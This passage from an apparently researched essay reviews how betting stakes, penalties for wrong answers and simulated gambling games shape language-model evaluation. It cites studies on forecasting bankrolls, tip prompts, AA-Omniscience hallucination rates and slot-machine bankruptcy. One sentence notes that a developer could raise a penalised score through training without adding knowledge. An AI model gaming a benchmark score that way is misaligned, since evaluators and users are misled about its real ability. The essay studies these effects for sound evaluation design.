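A forecaster could also produce much of the pattern by betting more on strong models, without knowing which questions they would get wrong. Always saying yes for the four strong models would have been right 94% of the time, better than the 89.1% for bets between 10,001 and 40,000 coins. Only the bets of 40,000 or more clearly beat 94%, and there were just 170 of them. A breakdown by round and by answering model would show how much information the stakes add.

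The control condition also didn't include any measure of confidence, so although the pilot shows that stakes carry more information than a yes or no, it can't show that they carry more than a rating from 1 to 10 would.

### Did the models try to maximise their coins?

A risk-neutral model maximizing its expected final balance would put nearly the whole first-round bankroll into maximum bets on its ten or so most confident forecasts and stake the minimum of one coin on each of the other 140 or so. It would do the same in later rounds with a larger bankroll.

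Suppose such a model backed only the four strong models and was right 94% of the time. Its bankroll would grow by a factor of almost 1.9 per round and finish at about 12.6 million coins on average. It would place about 130 maximum bets per run, or nearly 1,200 over nine runs. The real forecasters placed only 170 bets of 40,000 coins or more across all nine runs, and finished with an average of 6.7 million coins.

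Caution doesn't fully explain the shortfall. A cautious forecaster could have spread its bankroll over all 100 forecasts about the strong models in each round, which would give the same average growth with little risk. By round 2, the forecasters had seen which models were strong, yet the average bankroll grew by a factor of only 1.6 to 1.7 per round. The forecasters were either holding coins back or putting too many on weaker forecasts.

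Qwen took bankroll preservation to an extreme in round 1 of its second staked run, betting one coin on every question, including questions where it must have had a good idea of the answer. Its stakes in that round therefore gave no information about its confidence. Qwen then bet much more heavily and finished with 6.3 million coins.

The stakes therefore put forecasts in roughly the right order of confidence but did not follow the stated goal. This matters if an evaluator ranks forecasters by their coins. The least accurate of the nine staked runs, by Mistral, was right 76.8% of the time and finished fourth, with 6.7 million coins. Another Mistral run was right 82.3% of the time and finished last, with 4.8 million. Some of that difference may reflect real skill at betting less on less reliable forecasts, but the final balance would still be a poor substitute for the accuracy score.

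### Promised payments and threats

Other researchers have studied a simpler stake, in which the prompt promises the model money or threatens it but gives it no balance to manage. The idea spread through a social media post that suggested offering chatbots a tip for a better answer. *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) tested it on GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, using prompts that offered tips from $1 to $1,000 and one that said there would be no tip.

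*Artificial Effort* reports a much larger test of 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The models did eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers, counting zeros in a grid and solving small sudokus. One version of the prompt promised $0.50 for each correct answer, and another said there was no payment. Two more versions kept these payment terms but told the model that it was a human participant. A fifth version mentioned neither money nor humans.

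Average accuracy was 68.6% when the prompt promised payment and 68.1% when it said there was none. When the prompt also cast the model as a human, accuracy was 68.6% either way. Each figure rests on 3,680 answers, so a large average effect is very unlikely. An average would hide some models improving while others got worse, but a check for this found no consistent pattern. Most differences for a single model on a single task were at most two answers out of 20.

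Their explanation is that a language model has no effort to hold back, because its architecture fixes the amount of computation each query triggers. This seems too strong, since a model that reasons before it answers can use more computation by reasoning for longer. The experiment left limited room for that because it capped each response, including any reasoning, at 2,048 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

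Zhou and Ackerman found that models did better work when a prompt urged them to, but not measurably better work when promised an outcome they preferred. They told models that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's work won a competition. Some of these outcomes had ranked high in the model's own earlier choices, and others had ranked low. Work done for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the prompt instead stressed the importance of the competition and the need to perform well, the work won 76.8% of comparisons against work done without that appeal.

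Promises seem to affect what models choose. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) tested five older models, including GPT-4o, on about 1,300 small tasks. In one experiment, models chose between two tasks. When the prompt offered $1,000 for one of them, the models picked that task 81% of the time on average, compared with 50% without the reward. A threat of punishment raised the figure from 50% to 62%, although GPT-4o tended to avoid the threatened task. Saying that effort on the task would be pointless cut the figure to 12.5%.

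The effects on the quality of the work were less consistent, with some rewards or threats slightly helping some models but not others. A threatened loss of money worked better than a promised gain for four of the five models, and made their answers longer. Only the discouraging messages reliably changed quality, and they made it worse. GPT-4o graded all the answers, including its own, so small differences in the scores deserve some caution.

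Praise can likewise change a model's style more than its skill. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) tested GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, on maths problems with prompts that rewarded either caution or confidence. The model hedged in 12.5% to 17% of its answers under the caution prompt and 4% under the confidence prompt. With a medium amount of reasoning, its accuracy was the same under both. With more reasoning, it got 19 of 24 problems right under the caution prompt and 16 under the confidence prompt, a difference that could easily be chance.

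If this pattern holds, promised rewards are unlikely to distort a test that only counts right answers. They are more likely to distort a test with stakes, because its score also depends on which bets a model accepts and how much it wagers.

Tips had no effect in the experiments, but that result may not carry over to the LLMCoin bankroll, which is a binding incentive. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* found that binding incentives, such as winning or losing a committee decision, changed how models behaved. Purely verbal incentives made no difference in an inbox-sorting task, as the researchers had predicted before running it.

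Even penalties that affect the score may not change how models behave. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that models answered almost as readily when the prompt set the penalty for an error at 100 points as when it set it at 0.1.

### Models that bet on their own answers

In LLMCoin, models bet on the work of others. In Wang's MIRROR benchmark, they bet between 1 and 10 points on each of their own answers, and win or lose that amount. All 16 models answered more questions correctly in this format than when they answered freely.

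However, the betting prompt also imposed a fixed layout, which might help a model or make its answers easier for software to mark. Wang therefore gave three of the models a control prompt with the same layout, which asked for a confidence rating from 1 to 10 instead of a bet. LLMCoin lacks such a control. Average accuracy was 56.6% for free answers, 60.6% with ratings and 70.7% with bets. Wang attributes the 10.1-point difference between ratings and bets to the betting.

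That figure is less reliable because the questions differed. The accuracy with ratings covers 200 questions, while the other two figures cover only the about 125 of them that had earlier results. Those questions may have been easier, since the same three models gave correct free answers 56.6% of the time here but only 38% of the time on the full benchmark.

If ratings and bets produced the same accuracy on the 125 shared questions, the overall figure of 60.6% with ratings would imply about 44% accuracy on the remaining 75, which is quite plausible for these models. The whole effect of betting could therefore come from the choice of questions. Scoring the ratings on just the 125 shared questions would show whether it does.

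MIRROR also tests whether bets agree with other signs of confidence. The same models could decline a question, choose between an easy and a hard one, or hand the problem to a tool, and Wang also measured how much they hedged in free answers. If these five signals reflected a single sense of confidence, they should rise and fall together. Across the eight models with enough data, the average rank correlation between the signals ranged from −0.06 to 0.36, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. A model's bet on a question is therefore a poor guide to whether it would decline that question.

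Bets can also be far too high overall. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, had ten models debate one another and privately bet from 0 to 100 on their own victory. They told the models to think of the bets as dollars, but no money changed hands. Since one side has to lose each debate, the average bet should be 50. It was 72.9 after the opening speeches and rose to 83.3 by the end. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides put their chance of winning above 75%.

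When each model debated a copy of itself, the average opening bet was still 64.1. It fell to 50 when the prompt stated that the chance of winning was 50%, but rose to 57.1 during the debate. The bets were badly wrong as probabilities, but they could still be useful for ranking if models bet more in debates that they went on to win.

A bet may also reflect something other than the model's estimate of its chances. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked four models for their confidence and later let them commit to an answer or abstain. Their stated confidence predicted this decision much better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Kumaran then removed the part of stated confidence that the models' internal answer probabilities could account for. What remained still predicted whether a model would commit, but barely predicted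 whether it was right. The study didn't test bets, but placing a large stake is a way of committing to an answer, so stakes could well have the same weakness.

An evaluator can measure a model's confidence without stakes or self-reports by asking the same question several times and counting how often the answers agree. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found that this agreement distinguished levels of confidence about twice as finely as the models' own statements, which changed with the format of the question, but measuring it cost about ten times as much.

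## Tests that deduct marks for wrong answers

A model that bets coins has to decide whether to take a risk and how much to bet. On a test that deducts marks for wrong answers, it only has to decide whether to risk an answer, because every question carries the same stake. No balance carries over from one question to the next.

### When it pays to answer

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs k points, and "I don't know" scores 0. If the model's chance of being right is c, answering earns an average of

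c − k(1 − c)

points. This is above zero when c is greater than k/(1 + k). With a penalty of 1 point, the model should answer if it is more than 50% sure. With a penalty of 9, it needs to be more than 90% sure. With no penalty it should always answer, because even a wild guess might be right.

Suppose two models with the same knowledge take a test of 100 questions. Both are certain of 60 answers and have a 40% chance of being right on each of the other 40. One model answers every question, and the other abstains on the 40 it is unsure of.

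| Average result | Answers everything | Abstains on 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 76 | 60 |
| Wrong answers | 24 | 0 |
| Score with a 1-point penalty | 52 | 60 |
| Score with a half-point penalty | 64 | 60 |

The guessing model has higher accuracy but scores lower on average under the 1-point penalty. The ranking changes at a penalty of two-thirds of a point, where the threshold for answering is exactly 40%. In about 7% of runs, the guessing model gets more than half of the 40 uncertain questions right by luck and wins despite the 1-point penalty.

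### The case for stating the penalty

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models keep making confident false statements partly because most tests reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it reviews mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a model that admits uncertainty scores lower than an otherwise identical model that always guesses.

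"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes adding a confidence threshold to the instructions of existing benchmarks, along with a penalty for wrong answers that makes answering worthwhile only above that threshold. For a threshold t, the penalty is t/(1 − t), which is 1 point at 50%, 3 points at 75% (the paper misprints this as 2) and 9 points at 90%.

If the instructions don't state the penalty for a wrong answer, each model has to guess how large it is. A heavy penalty then favours cautious models over bold ones, a light penalty does the reverse, and no model that makes mistakes can be best in both cases. If the instructions do state the penalty, one model could be best at every penalty level by answering less often as the penalty rises. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. An evaluator can check for it by comparing accuracy and error rates across penalty levels.

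Penalties of different sizes can encourage the same behaviour. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), a correct answer at the 85% threshold earns 0.15 points and an error loses 0.85. Dividing both by 0.15 gives Kalai and colleagues' rule. The scale matters if an evaluator adds up scores from several thresholds. Under Kalai and colleagues' rule, one error at the 90% threshold loses as many points as nine errors at 50%, so questions with the strictest thresholds could dominate the total.

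### Do models adjust to a stated penalty?

The models that Wang and colleagues tested hardly adjusted to penalties for wrong answers, even a penalty of 100 points. At that penalty, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. On Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard expert questions, GPT-5-nano reported an average confidence of 51%. At penalties of 10 or more, its decisions to answer or abstain matched its stated confidence only 19% of the time.

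Wang and colleagues also calculated how each model would score if software applied the correct threshold to its stated confidence. All ten models' exam scores improved, and GPT-5-nano's rose from −0.69 to almost zero. But besides ignoring the penalty, the models were too confident, so even with the correct threshold all ten would have done better by abstaining from every question, which scores zero.

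Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made little difference. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model's stated confidence may not match its internal uncertainty, and that its decisions could be more consistent with the latter.

Training can make a model respond to the threshold. In an earlier attempt, however, researchers trained a model with many different thresholds, and its error rate changed little with the threshold stated in the prompt. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to the training method. The model writes a group of responses to each question, and the method subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation.

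Suppose half of the responses in a group are wrong and the other half abstain. A wrong answer's reward is 1 point lower than an abstention's at a 50% threshold and 9 points lower at 90%. After the division, abstaining counts as +1 and a wrong answer as −1 in both cases, so the model can't learn that errors lose more points at the higher threshold.

He and colleagues removed the division and gradually scaled down the rewards at high thresholds to keep training stable. As the threshold in the prompt rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions a small Qwen model abstained on rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 68% to 81%. The model adjusted in the right direction, but its accuracy at the highest threshold was still well short of 90%.

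If models learn in training how to respond to a penalty, a developer could raise its model's penalised score without teaching the model any new facts, which complicates the case for stated penalties.

### How AA-Omniscience scores models

AA-Omniscience is a test of factual knowledge from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models answer without search tools, and a grading model marks each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

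The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. A wrong answer loses 1 point, while partial answers and abstentions score zero, so a model does best by answering when it is more than 50% likely to be correct. Luck has little effect because there are so many questions, and scores barely changed when the firm ran a sample of models ten times each.

AA-Omniscience's prompt tells models that saying they don't know is better than giving a wrong answer, but it doesn't state the penalty, so each model has to decide how confident it must be to answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) estimated that Qwen 80B was as likely to answer as to abstain when its confidence was about 67.5%. That threshold would be right if a wrong answer lost about twice as many points as a correct answer earned. On AA-Omniscience, a model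 using it would skip some questions that it could raise its expected score by answering.

Most models have had the opposite problem. When the benchmark launched, a model that abstained from every question would have scored zero and outranked 33 of the 36 models tested. Jackson and colleagues call this a limitation and suggest that a later version could reduce the penalty to half a point.

Artificial Analysis also reports a "hallucination rate". It takes all the questions that a model did not answer correctly and counts the share on which it gave a wrong answer, as opposed to a partial answer or an abstention. These are the rates for some leading models in late 2026:

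| Model | Month | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | October | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | October | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | October | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | November | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | November | 59% |

All the figures come from Artificial Analysis. The Google figures are from the leaderboard for *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the Anthropic figure is from *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and the OpenAI figures are from *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). All five models ran at high or maximum reasoning effort.

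### Knowledge, calibration or risk attitude?

The hallucination rate is a poor measure of knowledge. In the 100-question test, the guessing model's rate is 100% and the abstaining model's is 0%, although both have the same knowledge.

A high hallucination rate does not prove poor calibration either. Suppose the two models had a 60% chance of answering each of the 40 uncertain questions correctly, and estimated that chance correctly. Answering them all would raise the average net score from 60 to 68, so a well-calibrated model maximizing its expected score would do so. Its hallucination rate would still be 100%, because it left nothing blank.

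The net score combines knowledge with willingness to answer, so models can reach similar scores in different ways. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported net scores of 42 for Argon and 43 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the original version of the test. Argon answered 50% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 15%, so it was wrong on about 8% of all questions. Astra answered 63% correctly and had a hallucination rate of 51%, so it was wrong on about 19%.

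Astra therefore gave about 13 more correct answers and 11 more wrong answers per 100 questions than Argon. These totals fit two explanations. The models may have had the same knowledge, with Astra also answering questions on which it had a roughly even chance, or Astra may have known more and guessed more recklessly when it didn't know. An evaluator could learn more by asking Argon for its best guess on the questions it declined.

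The size of the penalty also affects which model scores higher. With no penalty, Astra leads Argon 63 to 50. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, the same answers give Argon about 28 and Astra about 6. This rescoring is fair to both models because the prompt included no penalty for them to respond to.

The choice of penalty also affects the order at the top of the current leaderboard. Of the models listed, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, but its net score of 46 put it third. Carbon came first with 54. Carbon's net score and hallucination rate imply that it got about 59% of questions right and under 5% wrong, while Fable 5.1 got about 22% wrong. With the half-point penalty that Jackson and colleagues suggest, Fable 5.1 would score about 57 and Carbon about 56.

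Artificial Analysis also uses AA-Omniscience in its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine benchmarks. In the version announced in October (Artificial Analysis, 2026), accuracy on the test makes up 10% of the index and "non-hallucination" another 5%. If non-hallucination is 100% minus the hallucination rate, this weighting can reward the opposite behaviour to the one the net score rewards.

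Suppose the two models in the example had a 90% chance of being right on each of the 40 uncertain questions. The model that answered everything would have an average net score of 92, against 60 for the one that abstained. But it would earn only 9.6 points towards its index score, against 11 for the abstaining model, because every question it failed to get right was a wrong answer rather than an abstention. This case is extreme, since leading models do sometimes abstain, but it shows how much a model's apparent ability can depend on the scoring formula.

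A model's hallucination rate can change between versions of a test. Argon's was 15% in September and 4% on the revised test in October. Artificial Analysis had removed easy questions, added new ones and corrected faulty ones, which may explain some of the drop.

### Negative marking in human exams

Exam designers have dealt with the same problem for much longer. Under the traditional correction for guessing, a student loses a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a question with five options. Answering therefore breaks even at a 20% chance of being right, the same as a random guess. A student who can rule out one option has a 25% chance and gains a sixteenth of a point on average by guessing. As Frary explains in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, examinees are therefore told to leave a question blank only if they would be guessing among all the options.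 Students who are more cautious than this lose marks on average.

Baldiga (2014), in *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*, tested whether this caution differs between people with the same knowledge. In the study, 406 participants from the Boston area answered practice questions from the SAT II history tests, which American students took for university admission. Everyone answered every question when there was no penalty for errors. With a penalty, women answered significantly fewer questions than men, although Baldiga found no difference in their knowledge or confidence. Among people with equal knowledge, those who skipped questions scored significantly worse.

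Differences in risk preferences explained less than half of the gap between men and women. If the same is true of models, an evaluator couldn't remove the distortion just by measuring a model's risk preferences with gambles and adjusting its score.

Rewarding blanks has a similar effect to penalising errors. In *Brave Boys and Play-it-Safe Girls*, Iriberri and Rey-Biel studied about 10,000 multiple-choice maths tests. Blanks and wrong answers both scored 0 on half of the questions, and a blank earned 1 point on the other half. Girls left significantly more blanks than boys when blanks earned a point, and this lowered their final scores. The difference was larger among high-ability students, so some of the students who knew the most lost marks.

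A penalty for wrong answers and a reward for blanks can be the same rule on different scales. On a five-option test, scores of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a blank and −0.25 for an error can be rescaled to 1, 0.2 and 0. But *On the strategic equivalence of multiple-choice test scoring rules* (Espinosa Alejos and Gardeazabal) shows that such rules are equivalent only for risk-neutral students. Rewording a penalty as a reward may therefore change how a model behaves, even if its best strategy stays the same.

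The distortion may still be worth accepting. In *Optimal Correction for Guessing in Multiple-Choice Tests*, the same two economists simulated exams and found that the best penalty was fairly high. That penalty put risk-averse students at a disadvantage, but this effect was small compared with the measurement error from guessing that the penalty prevented.

That result may not carry over to tests of language models such as AA-Omniscience. The simulated students responded optimally to the penalty, whereas Wang and colleagues' models barely responded. Also, without answer options, a model that knows nothing will rarely guess right, so a penalty prevents fewer lucky guesses. Direr adds in *How to score a multiple choice test?* that blanks also cause measurement error. In the earlier example, the abstaining model had a 40% chance of answering each of its 40 blank questions correctly, but its blanks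 look the same as those of a model with no idea of the answers.

Asking students how certain they are recovers some of this lost information. In certainty-based marking, which Tony Gardner-Medwin developed at University College London, students choose one of three certainty levels for each answer. Correct answers earn 1, 2 or 3 marks, and wrong answers lose 0, 2 or 6. The lowest level is best for a student who is less than 67% sure, and the highest for one who is more than 80% sure. Students who are too cautious still lose marks, since a student who is 75% sure earns 1 mark on average at the middle level but only 0.75 at the lowest.

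*Confidence Bench* applied a harsher version of this scoring to language models in early 2025. Models answered 100 questions and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 10. At full confidence, a correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong answer lost 100. The best of three models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored −574, while a single human tester scored 397. A model can score negatively even if it knows a lot, since one that answered 85 questions correctly but was fully confident every time would score −650.

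### Whether caution is part of the ability

An evaluator might reply that tests shouldn't separate willingness to answer from knowledge. For people who rely on a model for facts, one that abstains when it lacks the answer is more useful than one with the same knowledge that invents an answer. Jackson and colleagues defend the penalty on these grounds, saying it brings scores closer to how useful a model is in practice.

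This is a good reason to include caution in a score for reliability, but a weaker reason to call that score a measure of knowledge. It also does not determine how large the penalty should be. A wrong suggestion may do little harm when someone wants ideas and will check each one, but a wrong drug dose could do serious harm. Kalai and colleagues concede that the ideal penalty would reflect the likely harm, which depends on the application and the user, and they settle for stated thresholds that may be somewhat arbitrary.

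In the September results, Argon and GPT-6 Astra were about equally useful to a user who loses as much from an error as they gain from a correct answer. If an error loses the user nine times as much, the same answers give Argon about −18 points and Astra about −107, and the user would be better off without either model. Both might do better if the prompt stated the larger penalty, but only if they then answered less often.

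## Gambling experiments in which models choose their own bets

In a gambling game, a model can choose how much to risk and keep betting until it has nothing left, whereas on a test with deductions the evaluator sets the penalty for a wrong answer. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) studied when models with this freedom bankrupt themselves. They call betting "addiction-like" when it matches clinical signs of problem gambling, and they do not suggest that models feel any craving.

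### A losing slot machine

Six models played a simulated slot machine, starting each game with $100. The machine paid three times the stake in 30% of rounds, so a $10 bet returned $9 on average, and not betting at all gave the highest average balance. One rule fixed every bet at $10, and the other let the model bet any whole number of dollars from $5 to $100.

Lee and colleagues used 32 versions of the prompt, made by combining five optional additions: an instruction for the model to set its own target, an instruction to maximise its reward, a hint about a hidden pattern, the payout, and the win rate. Each model played 1,600 games under each betting rule, and every model went bankrupt more often when it chose its own bets.

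| Model | Bankrupt with $10 bets | Bankrupt with free bets | Average free bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0% | 5.4% | $23.80 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.0% | 6.3% | $10.80 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.0% | 20.5% | $17.60 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.0% | 21.3% | $23.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | $44.80 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | $20.00 |

Bet size alone explains part of this gap. With $10 bets, a model can't lose $100 in fewer than ten rounds, and the models stopped after two to nine rounds on average. A model that stakes all $100 at once has a 70% chance of going broke in the first round. When Gemini could choose its bets, about two-fifths of its bankruptcies came from a single large first bet.

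If an evaluator scored this game by average final balance, the score would depend only on the total amount staked, because every dollar bet loses ten cents on average. When the bet size was fixed, LLaMA staked about $90 per game and finished with about $90. When it could choose its bets, it staked about $570 and finished with about $40. The model and the odds were the same in both cases, so the drop doesn't measure how well it understands slot machines.

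Lee and colleagues also looked for loss-chasing, which means raising bets or continuing to bet to win back lost money. After a loss, the share of their balance that models staked rose by an average of 58% when they chose the bet size and 10% when it was fixed. The 10% rise occurs because a loss shrinks the balance while the bet stays the same. For example, a $10 bet is 10% of $100 but 11% of $90.

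The larger figure probably overstates loss-chasing, because the measure counts any fall in the share as zero. A model that picked $10 or $20 at random each round would show an average rise of roughly 25%, after wins and losses alike. The models also raised the share by 28% after a win.

### Choosing again after a loss

To rule out the effect of larger bets, Lee and colleagues set the same maximum bet under both rules. Three models had to stake the maximum every round under one rule and could choose any amount up to it under the other. They went bankrupt more often when they could choose the amount, at all four maximums tested. The difference was 7.3 percentage points at a $10 maximum and 45.3 percentage points at $70.

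Some of that gap comes from games in which the model never bet. GPT-4o-mini accepted the fixed $70 bet in only 36% of games but always bet when it could choose the amount. Gemini played nearly every game under both rules, so its results are easier to interpret. At the $70 maximum, it went bankrupt in 62% of games when it chose the amount and 20% when the amount was fixed. The bets it chose were smaller, but it made about twice as many of them.

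These games used a prompt with all five additions. With the basic prompt, two of the three models never went bankrupt under either rule, so being free to choose bets doesn't by itself lead to bankruptcy.

Another experiment gave LLaMA one extra freedom at a time:

| Betting rule | Bankrupt | Bet again after first loss | Average bet | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The game sets a $70 bet | 2% | 18% | $67.80 | 1.0 |
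| The model picks one bet, up to $70, and keeps it | 5% | 45% | $36.60 | 1.9 |
| The model picks a new bet each round, up to $70 | 85% | 100% | $30.90 | 15.9 |
| The same, up to $100 | 80% | 100% | $31.10 | 15.1 |

LLaMA's bankruptcy rate rose sharply only when it could choose a new amount after seeing the result of its last bet. It bet less on average than under the other rules, but it kept playing. This is stronger evidence of loss-chasing than the 58% figure, although it is more about continuing to play than about making larger bets.

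The fixed $70 bet may have made stopping more attractive. After one loss the model had $30 left, and its next bet would have been all of it. A model that can choose its bet can continue with $5, which may look harmless each time. Lee and colleagues also tried three other fixed bets, and LLaMA still went bankrupt in no more than 15% of games.

The third rule would produce very uneven scores. LLaMA staked about $490 per game, so it would finish with about $51 on average. Since 85% of its games ended at zero, the remaining 15% would have to average about $340. An evaluation with only a few runs could easily make the model look like a good gambler.

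### Goals that models set themselves

Lee and colleagues then let the six models choose in each round between leaving with their balance and taking one of three gambles. For a $10 stake, the gambles offered a 50% chance of $18, a 25% chance of $36 or a 10% chance of $90.

All three gambles return $9 on average, but the third has a much wider spread than the first, so a model's move from the first to the third is a clear sign of variance-seeking. If the riskier gamble also paid more on average, the same move might only show that the model was choosing the higher return.

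When the prompt asked models to set their own target, they went bankrupt in about 36% of games, compared with 19% otherwise. They also chose the riskiest gamble more often, in 38–42% of decisions, up from 26–32%. When the prompt told models to maximise their reward but didn't ask for a target, the bankruptcy rate stayed at about 19%.

The averages hide large differences between models. The target raised the bankruptcy rate by 24.5 percentage points across the four models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but by only 2 points across LLaMA and Gemma, an increase that could be due to chance. All three gambles had equal expected losses only in the LLaMA and Gemma games. In the other models' games, the riskiest and safest gambles also had equal expected losses, so comparing those two is still fair.

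Another problem with the OpenAI figures is that many replies hit the length limit before the model stated its decision. The software then recorded the last option the model had mentioned. Among complete replies, the share choosing the riskiest gamble rose from 5.5% to 19.6% when the prompt asked for a target. Asking for a target therefore increased choices of the riskiest gamble, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

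The models often raised their target after reaching it. GPT-4o-mini, for example, had doubled its money to $200 in one game when it wrote that it would aim for at least $500. A target can give a model a reason to prefer the riskiest gamble, with no change in its underlying taste for risk, because bold play gives the best chance of reaching a target in a losing game. But a model following this strategy should stop once it reaches the target, so the strategy doesn't explain why the models raised it.

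When the prompt asked models to set a target, they raised it in almost half of the games by a broad count, and in 25% to 37% by a stricter count that included only explicitly stated goals. An evaluator who asks agents to plan by setting milestones might get similar behaviour without intending to encourage risk-taking.

### What the prompt says about winning

Telling models to maximise rewards had no effect when they chose between gambles, but it raised bankruptcy on the slot machine. For LLaMA and Gemma, it did so nearly as much as letting them set their own target. Many evaluations tell models to finish with as much money as possible, and this wording could encourage bad bets.

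Models went bankrupt more often with longer prompts. Across four of the models, the bankruptcy rate when models chose their own bets rose from 11.5% with none of the five prompt additions to 59% with all of them. Among prompts with the same number of additions, Lee and colleagues found that stating both the win rate and the payout lowered bankruptcy by only 5 to 8 percentage points, although those two figures are enough to work out that the game loses money.

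Telling the models that the game loses money on average and that stopping at once maximises expected value worked better. Lee and colleagues tested this statement with a $70 maximum. When the models chose their own bets, adding it lowered Gemini's bankruptcy rate from 32% to 2%, Gemma's from 15% to zero and LLaMA's from 82% to 47%. The two OpenAI models never went bankrupt in this test, with or without the statement. Averaged over all five models, the gap in bankruptcy rates between chosen and fixed bets narrowed from 22 percentage points to about 8.

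Gemini's response suggests that its earlier losses came more from failing to calculate or apply the expected value than from a stable preference for risk. LLaMA still went bankrupt in almost half of its games after the prompt gave it the answer. This could reflect a preference for risk, but in a model this small it could just as well reflect poor instruction-following. The bankruptcy rate can't distinguish between these explanations, which would need different remedies.

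### Rich and poor personas

*Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (Dubedy, 2026) had GPT-4.1 play slot machines as a rich, middle-income or poor person, in sessions of up to 50 rounds. The model was not told the odds. One machine had fair odds, another had unfavourable odds, and a third had odds that improved after losses.

| Persona | Starting balance | Stated goal | Average rounds | Average bet |
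|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | $10,000 | Preserve wealth and avoid unnecessary risk | 1.1 | $9.64 |
| Middle-income | $500 | Grow steadily while managing risk | 7.8 | $22.48 |
| Poor | $50 | Take calculated risks to improve its finances | 37.4 | $6.74 |

The rich persona usually stopped without betting and placed only 16 bets in 150 sessions. The poor persona's bets were small in dollars but averaged about 13.5% of its starting balance, compared with 4.5% for the middle-income persona.

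Dubedy relates the pattern to prospect theory, an account of human choice in which people avoid risk when they are ahead of some reference point and seek it when behind. A simpler possible explanation is that GPT-4.1 just followed its prompts, which told the rich persona to avoid unnecessary risk and the poor one to take risks.

The balance, the goal and the social label all changed together, so their effects can't be separated. An experiment could vary them independently, for example by giving the rich persona's goal to a player with $50. *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, a 2026 study, comes closer to this by testing how a model plays poker when its own chips run short.

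The result still matters for evaluations that assign models a role. If a persona can change a session's length from one round to 37, Todasco's "expert gambler" label may have affected how much the forecasters staked.

### Describing the same money as a gain or a loss

A model that started with $100 and now has $55 could be told that it has $55 left or that it has lost $45. Such wording often changes people's choices, because they tend to take a sure gain over a gamble but will gamble to avoid a sure loss.

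In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) tested gain-loss framing with four scenarios, each worded once in terms of gains and once in terms of losses. In the gain version of one scenario, a safe option saves 200 of 600 people, and a risky option has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. The loss version says that 400 people will die under the safe option. Each option saves 200 people on average in both versions.

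With no further information, all six models chose the safe option much less often when the wording stressed losses than when it stressed gains. The gap ranged from 27 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 79 for Llama 4 Maverick, which chose the safe option 84% of the time under the gain wording and 5% under the loss wording.

The models could also read up to two, three or four of seven information cards before choosing. With four cards, GPT-4.1's gap fell from 62 points to 4, while GPT-4o-mini's rose from 60 to 66. Most of the cards counted against the risky option, so some gaps may have shrunk because the cards pushed the models towards the safe option in both versions, rather than because information made them less sensitive to wording.

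Chandramouli and Gernand ran these tests in November 2026, but used older models and turned off Gemini's reasoning step. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), Zhang, Cui and colleagues asked seven models, including newer ones such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, for advice on medical, financial, career and legal decisions. They described the same odds as either a chance of success or a chance of failure.

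The wording changed the advice in 32.4% of cases. Most changes were to or from "uncertain", and the models switched directly between yes and no in only 0.63%. GPT-5 changed its advice in about a third of cases. In a smaller test with three models, rewriting the probabilities in a standard form cut the rate of changed advice from 34.2% to 6.7%.

Here the loss wording usually made models more cautious, the opposite of what happened with the sure losses. Much of the difference comes from the tasks, because Zhang and colleagues' loss wording drew attention to the risk of acting, while Chandramouli and Gernand's made the safe option sound bad. An evaluator therefore can't assume that reporting losses will always shift a model's caution in the same direction.

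### Do models imitate human gamblers?

Models learn from text that includes many stories of people trying to win back their money, so they might bet like those people when a prompt mentions a casino. The models' explanations fit this idea. When they could choose their bets, five of the six models that Lee and colleagues tested wrote more about recovering losses after a losing round. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, wrote that "even occasional wins can quickly recover losses".

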